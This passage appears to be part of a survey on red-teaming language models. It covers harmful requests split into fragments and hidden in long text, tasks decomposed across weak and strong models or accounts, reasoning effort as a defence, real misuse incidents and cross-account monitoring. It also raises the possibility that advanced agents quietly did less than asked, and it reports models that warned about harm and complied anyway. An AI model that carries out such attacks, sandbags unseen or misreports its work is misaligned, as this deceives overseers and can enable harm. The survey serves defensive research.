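*LongGuard* also tested whether the cause was length itself or dilution by harmless text. The share caught fell from 76% to 25% when harmless text filled the extra space, but only from about 85% to 68% when repetitions of the unsafe passage filled it. Most of the loss therefore came from dilution. Something similar may happen inside a chatbot, but the question it is asked also matters. Fu and colleagues' question directed the models to the inserted facts, and the models still resisted 95% of the requests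 stated outright in 64,000 tokens of text.

Longer texts do not make every model less safe. On the hardest split, adding 64,000 tokens of text lowered the safety ratio for 12 of the 15 models, left it unchanged for GPT-4o mini, and raised it for Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking (from 29% to 64%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (from 9% to 36%). These last two may have lost track of some fragments in the longer text, but Fu and colleagues did not test either with harmless goals. *When Refusals Fail* (2025), a study of AI agents that use tools, also found that refusal rates shift unpredictably with length and that some models refuse much more often in longer texts. One of its models, Grok 4 Fast, has a context window of 2 million tokens but got much worse at its tasks by 100,000, so a model with a large window may not be able to use all of it, whether the task is harmless or harmful.

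### More reasoning effort

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a user can set how long that reasoning is. Fu and colleagues varied this setting on gpt-oss-120b while its parameters and safety training stayed the same. The table shows the model's safety ratio, averaged over the three kinds of split.

| Reasoning effort | No added text | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 72% | 12% |
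| Medium | 91% | 40% |
| High | 92% | 63% |

At 64,000 tokens, high reasoning effort cut the attack success rate from 88% to 37%. So the model could resist many of these requests but often didn't when it reasoned only briefly. With no added text, nearly all the benefit came from raising effort from low to medium. Extra reasoning helped most on the hardest split. Fu and colleagues suggest that reconstructing a goal and judging it draw on the same limited amount of reasoning.

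They also read gpt-oss-20b's written reasoning at 16,000 tokens and sorted its failures into two types. In one, the model combined the fragments but did not recognize the result as harmful. In the other, it gave a warning and complied anyway.

| Reasoning effort | Average length of reasoning | Safe answers | Harm not recognized | Warned but complied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 311 characters | 7% | 72.7% | 20.3% |
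| Medium | 1,949 characters | 60% | 21.7% | 17.7% |
| High | 3,884 characters | 76% | 13.0% | 10.0% |

When the model failed at low effort, it was usually because it never considered whether the goal was harmful. Extra reasoning removed most of these failures, but only half of those in which the model saw the danger and went ahead. These results are compatible with the studies of internal activations, because the model's activations might still have carried a signal of harm that it never wrote down. The results are also only correlations. More effort may change a model's style or lead it to consult its rules more often, and either could make it safer.

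This improvement required more than twelve times as much reasoning text at high effort as at low effort. Going from medium to high effort doubled the text but raised the share of safe answers by only 16 percentage points. Users pay for this text and have to wait for it, so developers have an incentive to keep it short.

Fu and colleagues also tested reminding the models to consider whether the combined information could cause harm. Averaged over all the splits and lengths, the reminder raised GPT-4.1's safety ratio from 20% to 76%, gpt-oss-20b's from 68% to 97% and GPT-5.2's from 78% to 99%. GPT-4.1 was therefore able to recognize the harm in most of the cases it failed without the reminder. The reminder also made two of the models refuse more legitimate requests on sensitive topics. GPT-5.2's refusal rate on these rose from 2.3% to 13.3% and gpt-oss-20b's from 4.7% to 11.7%, while GPT-4.1's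 fell slightly.

Safety training designed for reasoning models had a less favourable trade-off. Fu and colleagues tested two such methods on a small reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Both raised its safety ratio on requests stated outright from 72% to 100%. On split requests, the ratio rose from 34.2% to 55.0% with one method and to 82.3% with the other. But the trained models also refused 36.4% and 41.2% of a set of harmless questions, up from 1.6% before training.

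### Capability and safety across the 15 models

The next table gives each model's safety ratio on the hardest split, with the models ordered by long-query score. Fu and colleagues took this score, which rates how well a model answers long prompts, from the public leaderboard LMArena.

| Model | Long-query score | No added text | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 1299 | 86% | 40% |
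| gpt-oss-120b | 1325 | 93% | 37% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1327 | 32% | 32% |
| MiniMax M2 | 1344 | 72% | 58% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 1369 | 29% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1415 | 9% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1423 | 17% | 13% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1430 | 51% | 44% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1432 | 74% | 56% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1439 | 29% | 19% |
| GPT-5.1 | 1443 | 68% | 52% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1449 | 92% | 78% |
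| Gemini 3 Flash | 1468 | 18% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1479 | 84% | 42% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1490 | 28% | 11% |

Each percentage is based on 100 requests, so its standard error can be as high as five points. A difference between two models is unlikely to be due to chance only if it is about 14 points or more.

The correlation between the long-query score and the safety ratio at 64,000 tokens is about −0.2. With 15 models, it would have to be beyond −0.5 to be statistically significant, and leaving out Google's three Gemini models changes it to about +0.1. Among these products, capability barely predicts how well a model resists the attack. This is evidence against the claim that more capable products are easier to manipulate, but it also contradicts the hope that better reasoning will make models safer without further work.

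Pairs from the same company are more informative. With no added text, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was safer than the smaller Haiku 4.5 (84% against 74%), but at 64,000 tokens it was less safe (42% against 56%). Each difference alone is borderline statistically significant, but the difference between their declines is clearer, since Sonnet lost 42 points and Haiku 18. Across the three splits, Sonnet was slightly safer in all three comparisons without added text and less safe in all six with it. On two fragments at 64,000 tokens, the ratios were 58% for Sonnet and 79% for Haiku.

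The gpt-oss models also change order on the hardest split. The larger one goes from ahead (93% against 86%) to behind (37% against 40%), but the second difference is well within chance. Fu and colleagues repeated the test on these two models with all 520 AdvBench requests. The larger model was clearly safer with no added text (92.3% against 83.8%), but the two were about equal at 64,000 tokens (39.8% against 40.8%). On 100 requests from HarmBench, the larger model was still safer at 64,000 tokens (68% against 51%).

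A smaller model might lose less of its safety than a larger one as the text gets longer because it misses some of the fragments and can't reassemble the harmful request. This doesn't explain the gpt-oss results, since both models reconstructed almost all the harmless goals at 64,000 tokens. It could explain the difference between Haiku and Sonnet, because Fu and colleagues did not run the harmless test on either. Until someone does, the Claude result is suggestive evidence that greater capability itself makes models easier to manipulate, but a difference in safety training could explain it just as well.

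The differences between generations and companies are much larger. GPT-5.2, the more capable model, scored 78% at 64,000 tokens, while the older GPT-4.1 scored only 13%. Gemini 3 Pro has the highest long-query score in the table and the lowest safety ratio at that length. OpenAI evidently made a stronger model safer against this attack, which Google had not done with Gemini 3.

### Tests on later models

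These models now have successors. In *Divide and Inject*, Lee, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a related attack on seven models, some of them newer than these. They split an instruction into fragments and planted them in emails, chat messages and code repositories that an AI agent read while doing a task for its user. This is prompt injection, so a safe model should ignore the instruction whether or not it is harmful.

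Fixed fragments worked only 5.1% of the time on average, far less often than in Fu and colleagues' tests. One likely reason is that the user in those tests asked the model to combine the fragments, while here the user asked for something else. When the attacker could test and revise the fragments against the target model, the average rose to 61.4%, compared with 32.8% for a complete instruction revised in the same way. Length mattered here too. On four of the models, the revised fragments never worked without surrounding text but succeeded about three quarters of the time inside a longer text.

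Splitting the instruction helped much more on some models than on others. On Alibaba's Qwen-3.6-27B, a complete instruction succeeded 9.9% of the time and a split one 71.6%, a gap similar to the one Fu and colleagues found. On GPT-4.1 the rates were almost the same (56.8% and 58.0%), because that model often followed the complete instruction too.

Newer models were not always safer. The split attack succeeded 65.4% of the time against GPT-5.1 and 91.4% against Google's Gemma 4 31B. It succeeded only 8.6% of the time against the later GPT-5.6-Luna. Luna also completed 66.7% of its users' tasks during the attacks, more than any of the other six models, so it probably did not resist them through incompetence. Each of these rates is based on 81 combinations of a task and an attack goal. Lee and colleagues did not test two sizes of the same model, so their results cannot show whether the pattern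 in the Claude models continues in later ones.

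## Splitting a task into separate harmless-looking requests

Unlike a reassembly attack, a decomposition attack never shows the target model the whole task, so it does not test how the model would judge that task.

Suppose a school tells its homework assistant not to write essays for pupils. A pupil who wants an essay on the fall of the Roman Republic asks the assistant, in separate chats, for the main events, the views of two historians, and advice on how to order a historical argument. A simpler program on the pupil's laptop, which has no rule about essays, then turns the answers into an essay. The assistant has followed its rule, because nobody asked it for an essay. A more capable assistant would have given better answers, and the pupil would have ended up with a better essay, even if that assistant were no more likely to break the rule.

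### A weak model that splits and a strong model that answers

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) proposed pairing two models in this way in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*. They started from an argument by Glukhov and colleagues that refusals can never be a complete defence, because some harmful tasks consist entirely of harmless parts. Jones and colleagues added that many other tasks combine hard but harmless parts with easy but harmful ones. A strong model with safety training will do the hard parts, and a weak model without effective safety training will do the harmful ones.

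In the automatic version, the weak model receives the harmful task and writes several related harmless tasks. The strong model solves these, and the weak model uses the solutions to attempt the original task. For simpler cases, the researchers chose the split themselves. In one test, the goal was a working program with a deliberate security flaw. The strong model wrote a sound program, and the weak model then altered it. GPT-4 judged whether each of 300 results worked and contained the flaw, and the table shows how often they did.

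| Weak model | Alone | With Claude 3 Haiku | With Claude 3 Sonnet | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 11.0% | 8.0% | 10.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 2.3% | 1.3% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 39.0% | 39.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 42.0% | 40.0% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 25.3% | 24.3% | 29.7% | 31.3% |

Splitting the task does not help much without a second model. A weak model that did both steps itself succeeded at most 17% of the time. Claude 3 Opus never succeeded when it did both steps, because it refused to add the flaw.

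Jones and colleagues conclude that misuse will grow as both the weak and the strong models improve, but their evidence that improving the strong model matters is modest. Averaged over the five weak models, the success rate was 23.7% with Haiku, 23.7% with Sonnet and 27.5% with Opus. Opus was far more capable than Haiku, but perhaps even Haiku could write most of these programs. In a second test of the automatic scheme, on 130 hacking tasks, Mixtral's success rate rose from 10.8% alone to 17.7% with Haiku and 21.5% with Opus.

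The choice of weak model mattered much more. Replacing Llama 2 13B with Llama 2 70B raised the success rate about tenfold when paired with Opus. But size didn't reliably predict success here either, since Llama 2 7B did better than the 13B model and Mistral 7B did better than the larger Mixtral.

### When every part has to be right

A strong model can make a decomposition attack more successful without becoming any more willing to help. Suppose a task has n parts and fails if any of them is wrong. Let a be the chance that the model answers a part correctly, given that it answers, let r be the chance that it refuses a part, and let c be the chance that the attacker combines the correct answers successfully. If the parts are independent,

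success = [a × (1 − r)]^n × c.

The table assumes that the attacker always combines the answers correctly (c = 1).

| Chance that an answer is correct | Six parts, no refusals | Twelve parts, no refusals | Six parts, 10% chance of refusal on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 12% | 1% | 6% |
| 0.95 | 74% | 54% | 39% |
| 0.99 | 94% | 89% | 50% |

A model that gets 95% of the parts right instead of 70% completes six times as many six-part tasks. Improving from 95% to 99% on each part removes more than three quarters of the remaining failures on six-part tasks. Refusals also compound. If the best model in the table refused one part in ten, its success rate would fall from 94% to 50%.

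The simple formula assumes that getting one part right doesn't change the chance of getting the next one right, but errors probably cluster in difficult tasks. Suppose a model answers every part correctly in half of all six-part tasks and only 40% of the parts correctly in the other half. It gets 70% of the parts right on average, but it completes about 50% of the tasks, not the 12% that the formula gives. The formula can therefore greatly understate how useful a weak model is to an attacker. It also leaves out the attacker's ability to check answers. An attacker who can recognise a wrong answer and ask once more raises the chance of getting each part right from 70% to 91%, and the chance of completing all six parts from 12% to 57%.

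### Questions that weak models can't answer

An attacker gains little from splitting up a task that a freely available model can already do. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for questions that weak models get wrong, strong models with safety training refuse, and strong models that don't refuse get right. From 4,800 computer-generated candidates, they kept 50 multiple-choice questions on biology and some on cybersecurity.

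The researchers tested seven strong models on the biology questions, with the small Qwen2.5 7B as the weak model. The table shows how often the attacker got the correct answer. The improved attack used a model with extra training in splitting questions and produced more parts.

| Strong model | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreaks | Original split | Improved split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 41.6% | 46.0% |
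| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 52.8% | 65.6% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 68.4% | 74.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 82.0% | 81.2% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 52.0% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 79.3% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 45.3% | 50.6% |

Splitting questions into parts helped attackers most against the models that refused most often. It raised the success rate by 49 percentage points on GPT-5 but by less than 4 on o3-mini, which already answered most of the questions when asked directly. GPT-5 also resisted the four jailbreaks far better than any other model, yet it gave a correct answer about half the time when the question came in parts. Training a model to resist persuasion evidently gives less protection against attacks that don't rely on it.

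However, the most capable models did not give the attacker the most help. GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rates under both versions of the split. Both still refused many of the parts, with GPT-5 answering 48.3% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 42.0%. Apparently the parts were not harmless enough to hide the subject, so refusals limited the attacker more than gaps in the models' knowledge did. With only 50 questions, smaller differences in the table could be chance, and the attacker also gets some multiple-choice answers right by guessing.

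Brown and colleagues also checked whether splitting improves answers in general, as working through a problem step by step often does. On questions that the strong model was willing to answer, splitting gave worse results than asking directly, so the attacker's gain came from getting past refusals. Where the strong model refused the full question, splitting it into more parts gave better results. In the arithmetic above, more parts mean more chances to fail, but the parts of these questions supply background, and the weak model can sometimes work out the answer with some of it missing.

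### The model that directs the work

The weak model has to decide what to ask and how to use the answers. *Divide, Consult, Conquer* (Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters by letting weak models consult GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3. Each weak model had no safety training and ran on the attacker's own computer. It worked on the task itself and could ask the strong model questions along the way.

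For the cybersecurity tests, the researchers counted a task only if the strong model could solve it when allowed to but refused it under a written policy, and the weak model failed it with the same supporting software but without consulting another model. They could then credit any success to the consultation. The table shows how many of these tasks each weak model completed. CyBench consists of puzzles from security competitions, and BountyBench uses flaws in real software.

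| Test | Weak model | Consulting GPT-5.5 | Consulting Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyBench | Gemma 4 31B | 8 of 14 | 7 of 9 |
| CyBench | Gemma 4 12B | 2 of 21 | 4 of 15 |
| BountyBench | Gemma 4 31B | 3 of 9 | 2 of 3 |
| BountyBench | Muse-Glimmer-30B | 0 of 22 | 0 of 13 |

The larger Gemma model did much better than the smaller one with the same consultants. Its tasks were probably also harder, because the count excludes any task the weak model could solve alone. Muse-Glimmer-30B is almost the same size as the larger Gemma but completed nothing, so size alone is not enough. Russinovich and colleagues conclude that consultation amplifies the weak model's own reasoning ability rather than replacing it. In the formula, a low c limits what an attacker can get even from a perfect strong model.

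The effect was smaller on harmful biology requests, where a language model graded the answers out of 100. Gemma 4 31B averaged 62.3 alone, 75.3 with the supporting software, and 83.1 when it could also consult GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. More of the improvement came from the software than from the stronger model. The averages cover only eight scenarios, with margins of about 9 to 13 points, so the stronger model's contribution is uncertain. The cybersecurity results are limited because the strong models refused the full tasks under a policy the researchers added, which was stricter than the models' own safeguards. Each of the weak model's questions had to pass the same policy.

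A separate experiment shows that a model can solve some tasks beyond its own ability by directing a stronger model. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b solved none of a set of difficult CyBench tasks by itself. It solved between 36.7% and 40.0% of them when it directed several copies of the stronger GPT-5.2, none of which knew the full task.

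None of these experiments raised the strong model's capability while keeping its willingness fixed. Jones and colleagues came closest and found a small effect on one task and a somewhat larger one on the other.

### Seven agents and 253 split tasks

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) introduces DECOMPBENCH, a test for AI agents that use software tools. It contains 253 harmful tasks set in a simulated office with databases, shared files and a messaging system. The tasks fall into eight categories, including data theft, financial crime and tampering with records.

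GPT-4o split each task into three to nine parts, six on average. An agent then carried out the parts in order. The researchers cleared the conversation after each part, as if every request came from a different account. The agent could therefore learn about earlier parts only from the changes they had left in the files and databases. A task counted as complete only if the agent had made every change the task required.

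Seven agents attempted each task both whole and split into parts. Kothamasu and colleagues ran the three smallest models three times each, and the table gives the averages of those runs. The last column covers tasks that an agent did not complete even though it refused no part of them.

| Agent | Refused whole task | Refused a part | Completed split task | Failed without refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
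| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% | 32.0% | 66.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 5.5% | 53.0% | 41.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 5.7% | 68.3% | 26.1% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 9.1% | 64.4% | 26.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 93.7% | 16.6% | 48.2% | 35.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 6.2% | 68.1% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 14.6% | 42.7% | 42.7% |

Six of the agents refused about nine in ten of the whole tasks and completed almost none of them. When given the same tasks in parts, the agents seldom refused and completed between 43% and 68% of them. To check that the tasks required a capable agent, Kothamasu and colleagues gave the whole tasks to a small Llama model with its refusals removed, which refused none of them but also failed to complete any.

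Stronger agents did not finish more of the split tasks. Qwen3-Coder-30B, one of the weakest, finished the fewest, which fits the idea that an attack works only if the model is capable enough to carry it out. But among both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, the most advanced finished fewer than the cheapest, by 20 and 25 percentage points. These gaps are too large to be chance, even though the advanced models had only one run each.

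More frequent refusals explain part of the drop in completed tasks. From GPT-5-mini to GPT-5.6-Sol, refusals rose by 11 percentage points and other failures by 9. From Haiku 4.5 to Opus 5, refusals rose by 8 points and other failures by 17. Among tasks without a refusal, GPT-5-mini finished 72% and GPT-5.6-Sol 58%, while Haiku finished 73% and Opus 50%.

It is odd that stronger agents fail more often at a series of routine office jobs. After reading records of the agents' work, Kothamasu and colleagues attributed this to overthinking. The advanced agents may instead have noticed something wrong and quietly done less than they were asked to. The benchmark counts a refusal only when an agent explicitly declines, so it would record such behaviour as a failure of ability. Testing the agents on equally long but innocent tasks could distinguish the two explanations.

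Small differences in the success rate per part can produce large differences over a whole task. If every task had six equally difficult, independent parts, GPT-5-mini's 68% would correspond to a success rate of 94% per part, Opus 5's 43% to 87%, and Qwen's 32% to 83%.

When GPT-5-mini failed a real task without refusing, its first mistake came in the last third of the parts 57% of the time and in the first third only 28% of the time. If the parts had been equally hard and independent, slightly more first mistakes would have come near the start. The later parts may be harder, or they may depend on earlier work that looked correct but was not good enough. In one task, the agent misread a reply and passed on the wrong value, which made every later step fail. The success rate also did not fall consistently as the number of parts rose, although tasks with more parts differed in other ways.

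The parts looked harmless to three models that screen text for unsafe content, which passed about 97% of them when shown one at a time. If each part had an independent 3% chance of being flagged, about 17% of six-part tasks would have at least one flagged part. A service that could connect the parts might therefore detect more of these tasks than the single-request figures suggest.

DECOMPBENCH probably overstates how well the attack works on harmful tasks in general, because all its tasks were designed to split cleanly into separate requests. In the same study, splitting 365 tasks from an older benchmark raised GPT-5-mini's success rate from 32.6% to 48.5%, compared with a rise from zero to 68.3% on DECOMPBENCH.

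### Two records of real attacks

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a few. Their software divided the work into technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work.

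The attackers hid the overall task from Claude and also lied to it, saying that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, so the campaign was not purely a decomposition attack. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented results, so the attackers had to check its work. A more reliable model would have saved them some of that effort, which supports the point about accuracy on each part.

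Less than a year later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported that this way of working had spread to every class of attacker the company had investigated, from state services to individuals. It found no malicious cyber operations on the company's strongest models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, and credited their extra safeguards. The attackers Anthropic caught used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. This counts against the idea that attackers do best with the most capable model, though Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects.

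In August 2026, Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, published an analysis of prompt logs that attackers had accidentally left exposed. The attackers used several methods to get around the models' safeguards. Splitting tasks across sessions and files was effective. Claiming to own the system under attack was among the most common methods, and it often worked. *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* (Mascellino, 2026), a news report on the analysis, gives splitting more prominence than Talos does by putting it first.

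Talos also found that an attacker's existing skill largely determined how much a model could help. Novices produced working tools that they could not improve, while experts built sophisticated systems. This matches the laboratory finding that results depend heavily on who directs the work. In one case, a model built the basic tool and began to object only afterward, when the attacker's real purpose had become clear.

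Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the attackers relied mostly on closed models, which are available only through their makers' services. The attackers may have preferred these models because they were more capable. But Talos collected the logs from computers running tools such as Claude Code and Gemini, so closed models would make up most of the sample anyway. The logs also come only from attackers careless enough to expose them, and they do not give a success rate for any method.

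### Monitoring across requests

No single request reveals the attack, so a developer has to look at several together. Brown and colleagues (2025) measured how much this helps. They scored each detector by the chance that it ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

Meta's Llama Guard, checking one prompt at a time, scored 0.71 on jailbreak prompts but only 0.60 on the parts of split questions. Training it on examples of both raised the scores to 0.89 and 0.76. Adding a list of each user's most suspicious requests raised the trained Llama Guard's score only from 0.76 to 0.79, but raised the much larger Llama 3 70B's score from 0.71 to 0.86. Monitors, like attackers, can benefit from combining scattered information, so better models could strengthen this defence. The two detectors also differed in their training, however,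 so size may not fully explain the difference in their gains. Both became less precise when harmful requests made up only a small share of what a user sent.

That method assumes the service knows which requests come from the same user. In the 2026 study by Brown and colleagues, an ordinary monitor with a modest rate of false alarms caught essentially all of the split attacks that stayed in one conversation but only about 20% of those spread over several accounts.

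Brown and colleagues then built a monitor that groups similar requests from different accounts and has a language model examine any group that looks suspicious. In simulated traffic, it caught the distributed attacks about 30% earlier than an ordinary monitor and caused almost no delay for about 99% of requests. The advantage shrank as innocent traffic grew. Early detection matters because the service has to step in before the attacker has collected all the parts. In Anthropic's espionage case, the sustained activity also triggered detection eventually.

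*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a service cannot link an attacker's requests to one another, more protection generally means wrongly blocking more ordinary users.

### Easier to steer, or just more useful?

Whether decomposition attacks support the claim that capable models are easier to manipulate depends on what counts as manipulation. If it means weakening a model's judgement, they don't. The strong model answers harmless questions, as its developer intended, and a better model helps the attacker by giving more useful answers. The agents in DECOMPBENCH still refused most of the same tasks when they saw them whole. Jones and colleagues argue that even a perfectly aligned model could contribute to harm in this way, and that the risk would remain if jailbreaks became impossible.

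On a broader view, splitting a task counts as manipulation because it gets a model to help with something its safety training was meant to stop it from helping with. A person who unknowingly carried out a fraud in six small steps would feel manipulated, even if each step had looked like ordinary work. This view fits DECOMPBENCH best because the agent there makes the harmful changes itself rather than only supplying information, and it works in an office where the results of earlier steps are still present.

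A split task tests a model's judgement only if the model could have recognised the attack. If a weak model combines the answers on the attacker's own computer, the target sees no sign of the attack, and greater capability makes it more useful to the attacker but no easier to steer. Most of the evidence from Jones and colleagues, the covert misuse benchmark and Russinovich and colleagues is of this kind. An agent working where its earlier steps have left traces has some evidence of the larger task, so the attack partly tests its judgement. In DECOMPBENCH, the advanced OpenAI and Anthropic agents explicitly refused two to three times as many split tasks as the cheaper ones. They still missed most of the attacks, but on this measure they were harder to steer.

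## Reasoning before answering

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and users or developers can often set its maximum length. Allowing a longer chain makes a model more capable without changing its parameters or safety training, so it provides an unusually clean test of whether greater capability itself makes models easier to manipulate. The results are mixed. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) concluded in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* that reasoning can help detect harmful content, but that the leading reasoning models are often at least as vulnerable as ordinary ones.

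### How reasoning could help or hurt

Suppose a quiz company tells its chatbot not to reveal tomorrow's answer, which is Lisbon. A player asks whether the answer is a city, then whether it is in Europe, then whether it is west of Madrid. A model that replies at once may treat each message as an ordinary geography question. If it first writes out what the player has learned so far, it may notice that the questions are narrowing down the answer, recall the company's rule and infer what the player wants.

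But the model may also write that the player only wants a hint, that a hint is not the answer, and that helping is therefore fine. A longer chain of reasoning has more steps at which such an excuse can appear. Reasoning also makes a model better at complicated tasks, including those an attacker gives it. It should therefore raise u in the formula u × (1 − r), but it could raise or lower r.

### Small DeepSeek models with reasoning on and off

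Some of the clearest evidence that reasoning hurts comes from *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested three small models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek had made them by training Qwen and Llama models on the written reasoning of its much larger DeepSeek-R1. The table shows attack success rates on StrongReject and HarmBench, two public collections of harmful requests, and on WildJailbreak, a public collection of single-prompt jailbreaks.

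| Model | StrongReject, on | StrongReject, off | WildJailbreak, on | WildJailbreak, off | HarmBench, on | HarmBench, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 70.9% | 3.1% | 79.6% | 24.8% | 68.8% | 11.2% |
| 8B | 32.3% | 3.6% | 71.1% | 27.0% | 65.0% | 10.2% |
| 14B | 53.7% | 0.5% | 66.8% | 14.5% | 49.0% | 4.0% |

Chen and colleagues also limited reasoning to various lengths, from 1,024 tokens down to fewer than ten. On StrongReject, attack success fell fairly steadily as the limit got shorter, and was lowest with reasoning off. They call this a positive correlation between length and safety, but their measurements show a negative one. On WildJailbreak, the success rate stayed high down to about 32 tokens and dropped sharply only below that.

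Turning reasoning off as a defence can make a model much worse at solving problems. The 7B model solved 50.0% of a set of competition mathematics problems with reasoning and 19.3% without it. Chen and colleagues therefore trained each model to make the same refusal decisions with reasoning on as it had made with reasoning off. Attack success on StrongReject fell to 3.4% or less for all three models, and the 7B model still solved 46.0% of the mathematics problems. A model can evidently reason at length and still refuse harmful requests if it is trained to do so.

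### An escalation attack on four sizes

In *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models*, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in the same family of models. When asked to label requests as harmful or benign, the models were almost perfectly accurate, as ordinary chat models were. Yet the reasoning models gave far more harmful answers than the chat models. In one case, a model reasoned that writing a sexist email would be unethical, then wrote it because the user had asked. Husieva and Alvarez found that models in escalating conversations showed a similar gap between detecting harm and refusing.

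The structure of the reasoning is to blame, according to In and colleagues. They argue that training on mathematics and code had taught the models to understand a problem and then solve it, without first deciding whether they should. They fine-tuned the models on 1,000 examples in which the model restates the request, judges whether it is harmful, and then either refuses or solves it.

They then ran Crescendo on models of four sizes, with GPT-4o as the attacker and up to eight turns. The table gives the attack's success rates against the original models, models trained with two earlier methods (SafeChain and STAR-1), and models trained with the new method.

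| Model | Original | SafeChain | STAR-1 | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 40% | 20% | 0% | 10% |
| 8B | 50% | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| 14B | 60% | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| 32B | 60% | 50% | 50% | 20% |

Attack success rose with model size in the original models but showed no trend with size after the new training. Each figure comes from only ten tasks, so the rise from 40% to 60% is a difference of two tasks and could easily be chance. The 8B model is also the only one of the four built on Llama rather than Qwen.

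In the STAR-1 column, none of the 20 attacks on the two smaller models succeeded, compared with nine of the 20 on the two larger ones. This difference is unlikely to be chance. On single prompts, STAR-1 protected all four sizes about equally well, with average attack success rates between 17.6% and 22.6%. The larger models were more vulnerable only when the attack ran over a conversation, as one would expect if their ability to follow the conversation helped the attacker. The new method's results suggest that better training can remove this difference, as training against Red Queen conversations did.

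The new method made the models more cautious in general. They refused 11% to 32% of a set of harmless but suspicious-looking questions, while the original models refused less than 1%. Using 3,000 training examples instead of 1,000 reduced the refusal rate to 2.4% on the two models that In and colleagues tested.

On StrongReject, Chen and colleagues found the 14B model safer than the 7B one, while In and colleagues tested the same models and found the 14B slightly less safe (78.9% against 73.5%). The two studies used different judges and settings, so it remains unclear how model size affects safety on plain requests.

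### Kimi K2 and its reasoning version

TEMPEST, the automated attack that runs several conversations side by side, gave the opposite result on a much larger model. It succeeded against Kimi K2 97% of the time and against Kimi K2 Thinking, which reasons before it answers, 42% of the time. The average number of turns rose from 1.6 to 17.2. With 100 requests per model, a gap of 55 percentage points is too large to be due to chance.

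Young attributes the difference to reasoning, because the two models have the same design and number of parameters. However, Moonshot AI released them as separate models, and Kimi K2 Thinking's further training may have changed how readily it refuses. The experiment also covers only one pair. Cogito 2.1, which Young also classes as a reasoning model, gave in to 96% of the requests, so being a reasoning model is not enough to resist the attack.

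### Spending more computation on each answer

The case for reasoning as a defence goes back to *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025). The OpenAI researchers varied how much computation the company's o1-preview and o1-mini models spent on reasoning, without training them against the attacks.

Many of the tests used harmless arithmetic. The model had to solve a problem while ignoring everything inside a marked block of text controlled by the attacker. The attacker tried to make it answer 42, the right answer plus one, or seven times the right answer. One attack, called many-shot, filled the block with examples of the wrong behaviour. Longer attacks worked better, but at any given length, their success rate fell towards zero as the model did more reasoning.

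When the attacker tried to make the model output seven times the right answer, the attack's success rate first rose as the model used more computation, then fell. Zaremba and colleagues believe that at the lowest level of computation, the model did not have enough to follow the attacker's pattern. In the formula, a little reasoning raised u, and more reasoning then raised r. Some studies of planted instructions found the same rise and fall across model sizes, but here it appeared within a single model.

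Extra reasoning also reduced the success rate of instructions planted in web pages, to zero in most settings, and made the models more resistant to a set of 35 known jailbreaks. But an attacking model that could rewrite a harmful request up to 25 times usually succeeded within a few attempts, however much the target reasoned.

Zaremba and colleagues attribute this failure to ambiguity. The attacker often removed the harmful purpose from a request, and the judge counted an answer to the new version as a successful attack even though it may not have broken OpenAI's rules. This explanation is plausible, but it implies that reasoning before answering is a limited defence. Escalating conversations and split tasks also rely on requests that look acceptable by themselves, and thinking longer about such a request may only confirm that it is acceptable.

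Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview without knowing how much computation it was using. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five computation levels and 22.6 at the highest, with little difference among the middle three. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 25 of them would have about a 91% chance of succeeding at least once at the lowest level and still about 68% at the highest.

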